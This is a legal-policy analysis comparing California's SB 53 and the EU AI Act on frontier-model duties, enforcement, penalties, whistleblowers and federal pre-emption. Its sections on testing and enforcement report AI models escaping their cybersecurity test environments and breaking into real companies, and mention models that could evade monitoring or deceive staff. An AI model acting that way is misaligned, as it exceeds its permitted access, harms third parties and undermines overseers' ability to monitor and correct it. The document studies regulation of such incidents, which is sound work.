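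If two companies made the models, each might know only its own results. Reed and colleagues describe this as a general problem in AI supply chains. Companies keep what they know about risks confidential, and risks that come from the interaction of several companies' technologies may not appear until somebody uses the finished system. The AI Office would receive both Model Reports and could notice that the models' strengths complement each other. But the Code does not require the Office to compare reports for this purpose, and the Office's duty of confidentiality would limit what it could tell either company about the other's model.

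#### Under SB 53

California's SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how it decides whether "a frontier model" has dangerous capabilities. The developer could test each model alone, follow its framework exactly, and publish accurate transparency reports on Finder and Breaker without mentioning the two in combination. The law allows developers to test combinations but does not require it.

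The definition of catastrophic risk covers more than the framework's tests have to. The developer's activities with a frontier model must materially contribute to the harm, and the incident must involve "a frontier model" doing one of the listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack. The text does not require these to be the same model. If Breaker used a flaw that Finder had found and caused $1.2 billion in damage, the risk could therefore count as catastrophic for Finder's developer as well as Breaker's.

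If Breaker's training used too little computing power to make it a frontier model, this reading depends on arguing that finding the flaw was itself part of the cyberattack. It also requires that the attack took place without meaningful human oversight, so the cyberattack clause would not apply if a criminal directed both models at every step, however much damage the attack did.

A developer also cannot dismiss Finder's contribution by arguing that a competitor's chatbot would have revealed the same flaw. SB 53 excludes already public information only if it is available from a source "other than a foundation model". Without that limit, two developers could each cite the other's model as proof that their own added no risk.

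Testing every combination would be impossible, because a developer with ten models could form 45 pairs, and other companies' models would add many more. The developer could reasonably test the combinations it sells, those its own staff use, and those in which one model is strong at the stage where another fails. Neither the EU AI Act nor SB 53 clearly requires developers to test all three kinds.

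### Companies that hold a model they did not train

A company does not become a frontier developer under SB 53 by buying a model's weights, running the model on its servers for somebody else, or receiving access to test it, because the definition depends on training. The law would not require a buyer with $20 billion in revenue to write a framework, report an incident or protect the weights, even if it owned the most capable model in the world.

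Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". A sale of the weights fits this definition, so the seller must publish a transparency report on a new frontier model by the time of the sale. Its duties after the sale are less certain. It must report critical safety incidents involving "its frontier models", which could mean the models it trained or only those it still owns. If thieves took the weights from the buyer and used them to injure someone, the seller might have to report the theft once it discovered it. Under the narrower reading, possibly nobody would have to report it.

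The EU's definition is broader, because a company can be a provider under Article 3 of the EU AI Act without developing the model itself. A retailer that commissions a model and sells it under its own name is a provider. A retailer that buys a finished model and changes only the name is a harder case, because it did not have the model developed in the ordinary sense. It would more clearly be a provider if it also retrained the model heavily enough to pass the Commission's one-third test.

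Signatories commit to protecting a model's weights until the weights are public or the company has securely deleted them. Samwald and colleagues also expect a signatory to keep a register of every device and location where it stores the weights of an unreleased model. They do not explain how this applies to a copy that belongs to a buyer. The contract of sale could require the buyer to protect its copy, and the Code encourages agreements with licensees to share information about risk. But the buyer's promise would be to the seller, not to the AI Office.

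A host, such as a cloud company, may see more of a model's misuse than the developer does, because the host keeps the records of what customers run. If it offers the model under the developer's name, it is probably not a provider under the EU AI Act. California's SB 53 places duties only on the developer, so the host has none for that model, even if both companies belong to the same corporate group.

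### The tests that reached real companies

In 2026, models from Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Irregular, an Israeli start-up with about 45 employees, was involved in all of these tests and in a similar test of an OpenAI model, which was separate from the Hugging Face breach. The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models* reports that Irregular typically tells a model that it is in a safe environment and asks it to attack a target. In these tests, a wrong setting gave the models internet access.

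#### The developers' duties

SB 53 did not require the developer to publish a transparency report when it gave access to Irregular, an outside firm, because the law does not treat access mainly for evaluation as deployment. The statute also does not define "internal use", so it is unclear whether an outside firm's test counts as the developer's internal use. If it does not, the developer can also leave the test out of its summaries to OES. The law would then require no regular report on a stage at which developers may hand over models with few safeguards.

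The developers still had to follow their California frameworks, including any promises about third-party evaluators, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The break-ins probably did not meet SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident.

If the EU Code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches applies when there is no other harm, it runs from when the signatory learns that its model was involved, even if the tester knew earlier.

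Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company found its own cases, break-ins at three organisations, by reviewing test records. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that the earliest dated from April and that Anthropic had identified all three by 24 July. A five-day reporting deadline counted from then would have ended on 29 July. Anthropic briefed the Commission at some point before it went public on 30 July, so it may have missed that deadline.

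Google's cases happened in May. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google told the affected companies but saw no need to disclose the intrusions publicly because they had caused no harm. Google may still have owed the AI Office a confidential report, though it could use the lack of harm to argue that the breaches were not "serious". Meta, which has not signed the Code, could rely on the Act's narrower list of harms.

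#### The tester's duties

Irregular had no duties under SB 53, because it did not train the models, and none under the Code, which binds only signatories. The Code requires a signatory to choose external evaluators with relevant expertise, suitable information security and, if the evaluators need confidential information, an agreement to protect it. If an evaluator's security is poor, the AI Office can question the signatory about its choice, but the Code gives the Office no power over the evaluator. Contract law, negligence and computer misuse laws, which are separate from both regimes, might still apply to a tester.

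This matters most for information about a shared cause. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular told all four companies about the problem in late July and that they disclosed their cases separately, with Google last. In early August, for *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, Martin (2026) asked Irregular whether other clients had been affected. A spokesperson called the three cases then public "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" but would not elaborate. Each developer could report only what it knew about its own model, while Irregular could connect the cases but had no duty under either law to tell a regulator. It could only have reported to OES voluntarily, as a member of the public.

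SB 53 gives the tester's employees little protection if they report a problem themselves. An earlier version of the bill covered contractors, but lawmakers removed them, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The remaining rules protect certain employees of the developer. The Code's indicator on retaliation is not binding, but it is broader. It covers "any person" who gives the authorities information acquired through work for the signatory, which could include a tester's staff.

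After the incidents, Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Both laws already place that responsibility on the developer, which has advantages. The developer chooses the tester, decides which version of the model to provide, and can stop the test. Heavy duties on testers could also drive small firms out of a field that has few of them, and more developers could then use the Code's exception for companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator.

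But the developer may not control the settings of the tester's computers. Reed and colleagues propose dividing responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. Their research, which Microsoft funded, concerns businesses that use AI in regulated industries, so applying it to testers extends their proposal. Under this approach, the developer would remain responsible for its model, and the tester would have to keep its test environment closed and promptly report any escape to its client and the regulator. This would add little work for a careful tester.

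### When a developer changes hands or closes

Neither SB 53 nor the Code's safety chapter has a clause on mergers, sales or closures. The table shows which answers follow fairly directly from their wording and which a court or regulator would have to decide.

| Event | What the texts settle | What is inference |
|---|---|---|
| **A new owner buys the developer** | The developer keeps its duties, and the new owner's revenue counts towards California's $500 million test | How quickly a newly "large" developer must publish a framework |
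| **A company buys only the model** | The buyer does not become a frontier developer through the purchase | Whether the buyer inherits the seller's duties; who updates the EU Model Report |
| **The developer splits** | The company that trained the model remains its developer in California | Whether giving the model to a sister company counts as deployment |
| **The developer closes** | The duties to keep records and protect weights have no exception for closure | Who must carry them out after the company ceases to exist |

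#### Buying the company or only its model

If a new owner buys the developer's shares, the developer is still the same legal person, so it must keep following its California framework until it changes that framework. The new owner can order a weaker framework the next day, subject to the 30-day rule on publishing changes. If the developer has signed the EU Code, it must also keep up to date its EU Framework's description of who is responsible for risk, so replacing the executives in charge may require an update.

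SB 53 has no grace period for a developer that becomes "large" because of a takeover. Read literally, the law requires the developer to have a framework on the day the deal closes, although a court might allow a reasonable time. Conversely, if a wealthy parent sells a developer whose own revenue was only $100 million last year, the parent is no longer an affiliate, so it seems the developer could immediately stop being "large" and would no longer have to follow its published framework.

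A company that buys only the weights, however, would not be a frontier developer unless it has trained, or begins to train, a frontier model of its own. This would be true even if the seller's staff moved to the buyer and offered the same model to the same customers. American courts sometimes hold a buyer responsible for the seller's obligations when the buyer just continues the seller's business, and the instruction to interpret SB 53 liberally would support that. Without such a ruling, the framework could no longer affect the model in practice after the sale.

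In the EU, the seller will normally have placed the model on the market already, and a model can be placed on the market only once. A buyer that has not signed the Code has not promised to provide the six-monthly updates. The Commission could still treat a buyer that continues to develop and sell the model as its provider, but this would be an interpretation of the Act, because the Act's definition of a provider does not clearly cover this case.

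California could cover buyers through the yearly review of its definitions, which the California Department of Technology outlines on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. But the review's instruction on "frontier developer" refers to "developers of frontier models", so it fits a buyer that continues training a model better than a buyer that only sells it.

#### Splits and closures

A developer could also split into a research company that trains models and a sister company that sells them. Common ownership would make them affiliates, so the sister's revenue would still be counted with the research company's. But the split might make it unclear whether either company must publish a transparency report. If the sister is a "third party", the research company deploys the model by handing it over and must publish a report. Otherwise, the research company has deployed nothing and the sister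 is not a frontier developer, so neither has to publish one. A court would probably reject the second reading, because it would let any developer avoid the duty by splitting this way. The EU's definition of a provider covers the sister more directly, since the sister has the model developed and sells it under its own name.

Closure is the most difficult case, because a model's weights can outlast the company. While a bankrupt developer still legally exists, its duties should continue, even if an administrator runs it. The administrator's main task will usually be to pay creditors, and the weights may be the most valuable thing left to sell. The company also leaves records, including any redacted passages California requires it to keep and technical documentation the Code requires signatories to keep for at least ten years after a model's release. Neither text names anyone to take over the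 records or the weights when the company ceases to exist.

A regulator could ask a company in advance for a closure plan that states who would receive its safety records and when it would delete the model weights or transfer them to a buyer able to protect them. Such a plan would fit naturally in the Code's firm-level framework, but the Code does not include one among the framework's required contents.

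## Who checks compliance and what a breach costs

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, test the model, have it withdrawn and fine the provider. California relies on its attorney general, who can sue a large frontier developer for a penalty, but SB 53 gives no state body the power to test a model or inspect a developer.

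### The Commission's powers

The European Commission normally starts by requesting information. Article 91 of the EU AI Act allows it to ask a provider for the documentation the provider must keep and anything else it needs to judge compliance. The request must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a misleading answer. A company's lawyers can reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they write.

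If the answers to an information request are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, after consulting the AI Board. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, without first requesting information.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets out how far the European Commission can go when it evaluates a model. Officials can ask for the model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure it runs on and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. They can also make the provider switch off logs of the officials' activity. Otherwise, a provider could learn which tests the Commission uses and prepare its next model for them.

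The Commission can appoint outside experts to do this work. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts do not automatically disqualify an expert, but they could make recruitment difficult. Few people can test frontier models well, and many of them work for the developers, as Irregular did for four companies.

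Evaluations can show whether a model helps with cyberattacks, but not whether a company's risk officer is independent of its research team. To check firm-level duties like this, the Commission depends on documents and on a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal procedures. The Act's articles on information requests and evaluations do not mention visits to a company's offices.

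#### Restricting or withdrawing a model

Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is necessary and appropriate. The Commission can also request safeguards if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. It can fine a provider that ignores either kind of request. A provider can avoid further action by offering commitments, which the Commission can then make binding.

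In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. It needs both an initial finding that the provider has broken the Act and a risk of serious damage, for example to people's health. The measures can include keeping a model off the market, so the Commission could in principle stop a dangerous release if it learned of the danger in time. But a provider might challenge this power in court, because the Act's own list of measures doesn't include it. The power appears in the implementing regulation, which is meant to settle procedural details.

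#### Fines

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently in doing one of four things:

- breaking the Act's rules;
- failing to answer a request for information, or giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer;
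- refusing access to a model for an evaluation;
- failing to carry out a measure the Commission requested.

Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, excluding annexes. The Commission has five years from the breach to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, excluding time spent in court. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

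Breaking the Code of Practice is not in itself grounds for a fine. If a signatory ignores its own EU Framework, the Commission has to show that the company also broke the Act, perhaps by failing to mitigate a systemic risk under Article 55. The Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, which presumably favours companies that have kept them.

#### Models from before August 2025

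The Act gives providers until 2 August 2027 to meet its duties on models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 (activeMind.legal, *Article 111*), so the Commission cannot yet fine them for failing to do so.

The deadline is less clear when a provider keeps improving an old model. Suppose a company released a model in June 2025 and retrained it heavily in 2026. The Commission's guidelines treat later training as development of the same model, so the company could argue that it also has until 2027 to make the new version comply. The Commission could reply that the delay was meant to give providers time to document finished models, not to build better ones. The question will matter less as companies replace older models with new ones, which get no extra time.

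### What the Commission has done since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks of gaining its powers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler's firm represents AI providers in the EU, so the earlier date is probably right.

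Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to developers of some of the world's most advanced models and covered the models' security, evaluation by outsiders and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The requests were titled "Simple request for information". For certain AI systems, companies can choose whether to answer a "simple" request, but providers of general-purpose models must answer under Article 91.

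In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission was building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models. These would let it check providers' claims directly. The Commission declined to give details or name the models.

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that by mid-October the Commission's AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had broken out of their test environments. It adds that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One reason for doubt is that some of the models had never been on the market.

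The AI Office sent both companies further questions on 6 November. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

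In its new questions, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, a problem OpenAI had raised in its system card for GPT-6 Astra.

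Virkkunen said that information requests usually come first and that an investigation could follow, which suggests that the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. By late November it had not announced a fine or a restriction on any model. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell ask EU leaders for evaluations, withdrawals and fines where needed. They also want the EU to verify what providers declare about their computing power and test results, since the AI Act's strictest duties depend on those declarations.

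### California's penalties

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer is liable for a civil penalty if it:

- fails to publish or send a required document, or produces one that does not meet the law's requirements;
- makes a false or misleading statement that the law prohibits;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- fails to comply with its own framework.

Penalties under SB 53 depend on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million each. Only California's attorney general can sue for them, so a customer or campaign group that finds a breach can do little except publicise it.

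The last item makes a company's own promises directly enforceable, unlike the EU's rules. If a developer promised to have outsiders test every model and skipped one, the attorney general would not have to show that the model was dangerous, whereas the Commission would have to connect a similar failure to a duty in the Act.

The California Legislature did not explain how to count violations. If a developer skipped a test it had promised for three models, a court could find one violation or three. It could also treat each day without a required report as a separate violation, though nothing in SB 53 clearly supports this.

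#### Smaller developers

SB 53's penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. If Firm A, which is not one, released a frontier model without the required transparency report, it would break the law but could not be penalized under that clause.

Other laws may fill part of this gap, because SB 53 explicitly preserves existing duties and remedies. California's Unfair Competition Law allows public prosecutors to sue over business practices that break another law. A court can order the practice to stop and impose penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The attorney general could argue that releasing a model without the required report is such a practice. Firm A could reply that lawmakers deliberately limited penalties to large developers. The attorney general's argument seems better, given that SB 53 preserves existing remedies, but no court has decided the point.

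Federal consumer law also applies to companies of any size. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has been investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others over harm to consumers. According to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026), the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages on 14 October for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and marketing. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law. Its powers would be more useful against a small developer that misled customers about safety than against one that published nothing.

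Employees can sue a frontier developer of any size if it retaliates against them for reporting catastrophic risks. For a small developer, such a lawsuit is the clearest legal consequence in SB 53 itself.

### The maximum for a $20 billion company

The table shows the maximum AI Act fine and the maximum SB 53 penalty for three of the invented firms from earlier.

| Firm | AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
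| **A:** $400 million revenue | €15 million, because 3% would be only $12 million | None |
| **C:** $20 billion revenue | $600 million | $1 million per violation |
| **D:** almost no revenue | €15 million | None |

California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation equals about 26 minutes of firm C's revenue, while the EU's maximum of $600 million equals 11 days of it. California would have to prove 600 violations, each deserving the full penalty, to reach the EU's maximum. The EU's rule is harsher on small firms relative to their revenue. The €15 million maximum applies to any provider with turnover below €500 million, and it could exceed firm D's annual revenue.

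These are maximums, and EU fines must be proportionate to the breach. The Commission has not yet fined anyone under these rules, but it has imposed large fines under other digital laws. In July 2026 it fined Google a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, as etailment notes.

A penalty of $1 million is unlikely to change firm C's plans if delaying a model by a week would cost far more. The lawsuit might still matter to the company, because it could make internal documents public and worry customers or investors. But the attorney general would have to be willing to spend months on a case that may bring the state very little money.

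### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, OpenAI was accused of breaking its own framework. On 5 February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. The company had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level but could not rule it out, so it added safeguards against the model's misuse for cyberattacks.

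The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, argued that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without another set of required safeguards, those against misalignment. Misalignment is the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, for instance by deceiving staff or sabotaging safety research. The group read OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as requiring these safeguards for any model with High cybersecurity capability.

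OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had intended the clause to cover only models that combined High cybersecurity capability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work for long periods without supervision. The company concluded from indirect tests and its experts' judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex did not have this ability. It maintained that it had complied with SB 53.

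The attorney general has not announced a penalty or a lawsuit over the release, so no court has decided which reading is correct.

OpenAI's answer plausibly explains what it meant, since a model that cannot act alone for long has less opportunity for sabotage. But the company handled uncertainty inconsistently. It assumed that the model had High cybersecurity capability because it could not rule that out, yet it assumed that the model lacked autonomy when it had only indirect evidence.

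The ambiguity may not protect OpenAI either. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if it was reasonable and made in good faith, but has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. A court would have to decide what the framework required. If the court accepted the company's later explanation too readily, developers would have a reason to write vague promises and interpret them afterwards.

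The attorney general would also have to prove that SB 53 covers the model, and OpenAI has not published the model's training compute. OpenAI might also argue that a coding model is not designed for general output, and thezvi's *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* describes it as a specialised model, not a general frontier one. That defence looks weak, because OpenAI advertised the model as combining coding skill with general reasoning and professional knowledge.

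#### The accusations in September

The Midas Project made a broader accusation after the release of GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's claim that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control. By then OpenAI had adopted its Frontier Governance Framework.

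The Midas Project found none of the newer framework's risk tiers in the system cards for Astra, GPT-5.6 or the preview version of GPT-5.6, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*. OpenAI rejected the accusation, saying it had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework and regards the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit legal requirements. The Midas Project replied that the older framework has no separate category for loss of control.

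This accusation is easier to check than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, because anyone can look for a tier in a system card. If OpenAI never assigned a tier, it may have broken its framework. If it assigned one but left it out of the card, it may have failed to summarise the results of its assessment, which SB 53 requires in the transparency report. OpenAI's best reply is that it did discuss the risk. Astra's system card describes how the model could evade monitoring, and SB 53 requires a summary of the results but not a tier number.

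If a court found one violation for each of the three releases, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

### How the authorities find out

The Midas Project could work only from published documents. A company's staff are more likely to expose its internal failures, and SB 53 protects some employees who speak up.

A "covered employee" is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish or silence covered employees who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a breach of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The list does not include journalists or OES, although OES receives the companies' incident reports.

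SB 53's whistleblower protections would cover a researcher who tests models for help with biological weapons, but probably not a salesperson who sees an email about a cancelled test. California's older whistleblower law still protects the salesperson for reporting a suspected violation to the government, but it does not clearly protect someone who reports a danger that breaks no law. This is a serious limit because SB 53 lets developers choose their own risk thresholds, so a dangerous decision can be legal.

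If an employee sues and shows that reporting probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and can make it pay the employee's legal fees if the employee wins.

Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and quarterly updates to directors and officers, except any accused of wrongdoing. From 2027 the attorney general must publish an anonymised annual summary of the reports the office has reviewed.

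#### Why the whistleblower definitions are wider

The whistleblower rules cover foundation models of any size, not only frontier models, and count the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident if it damages property, even if nobody is hurt. These rules use the term "critical safety incident" only to define which employees are covered. The wider definition therefore protects more people, such as an engineer who guards a smaller model's weights, but does not require the company to report more incidents.

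The California Legislature gave no reason for the difference. One likely explanation is that employees may not know how much computing power went into a model and would hesitate to speak if their protection depended on it. Another is that letting an employee raise a concern costs a company less than investigating and reporting an incident. Employees of Firm C could report a catastrophic risk from its distilled model even though the model probably needs no transparency report. Employees of Firm B would have no protection under these rules because Firm B is not a frontier developer.

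#### Reports to the EU

The Commission has opened a tool for complaints, another for whistleblowers and a channel for businesses that build on general-purpose models, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the Commission's enforcement. The channel for businesses could be especially useful, because a business may notice that a model does not match its documentation. If its complaint leads to formal proceedings, the Commission must hear the business's views before closing the case.

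### Audits and registration in later laws

Whistleblowers cannot replace routine checks, because they have to notice a problem and take a personal risk to report it. Illinois's SB 315 addresses this by requiring yearly independent audits from 2028. California dropped a similar requirement from SB 53.

An auditor can check things that no test of a model would reveal, such as whether the company carried out every assessment it promised or gave its risk officer enough staff to do the job. But if the auditor only checks whether the company followed its own framework, a company with a weak framework can still pass.

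Auditors also need to be competent and independent, and a company that pays its own auditor may choose a lenient one. Two California measures address this. AB 1405 covers the registration and conduct of AI auditors, and SB 813 covers independent organisations that would verify the safety of AI models. Both focus more on who may do the checking than on which developers must be checked. Governor Newsom's expert panel went further and proposed mandatory testing.

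New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to register with the state. This avoids a basic problem in California, which has no official list of the companies SB 53 covers. New York is also creating an office within its financial regulator to oversee developers. The act's penalties are still small for a company like firm C, at up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

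Registration helps a regulator identify which companies to watch, and an audit gives it evidence about a company's conduct, but neither gives it the Commission's power to examine a model directly.

### Where federal pre-emption stands

Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts (overrides) it. As of early December 2026, no federal statute had pre-empted it.

President Trump tried to discourage state regulation with an executive order on 11 December 2025. It told the US attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026, the White House called for a single, light national standard. In July, the FTC sought comments on a proposed statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or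 Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute. EPIC argues that neither the president nor the FTC can cancel state laws without Congress.

The courts have not settled the matter. The Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's AI law, but the state replaced it before any judge ruled.

The main proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in July 2026. Like SB 53, it covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The original version would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those are the main subjects of SB 53 and the later state laws, although the word "new" might exempt existing duties.

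The bill changed direction after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. On 19 November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would make federal law a minimum and leave stricter state laws in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may proceed without her Republican co-sponsor, who has not agreed to the changes. The full new text is not yet public.

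A federal minimum is easy to apply to deadlines. If the federal rule gave developers five days to report an incident, New York's 72-hour rule would survive and California's 15-day rule would not. It is harder to compare a state law that makes companies publish their frameworks with a federal one that requires confidential audits, because they protect the public in different ways. Industry groups object that a minimum would still leave companies with different rules in different states. At a debate on 1 December, the head of one trade association called for consistent national rules, while a Republican legislator from Utah criticised a proposal to block state laws for three years. He called that "a lifetime in AI", according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

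If federal rules on reporting critical safety incidents are at least as strict as SB 53's, California's Office of Emergency Services can designate them as a substitute, and a developer can then choose to follow them. A developer that makes this choice and breaks the federal rules also violates SB 53, so California's attorney general could seek a penalty from a large developer even if federal officials did nothing.
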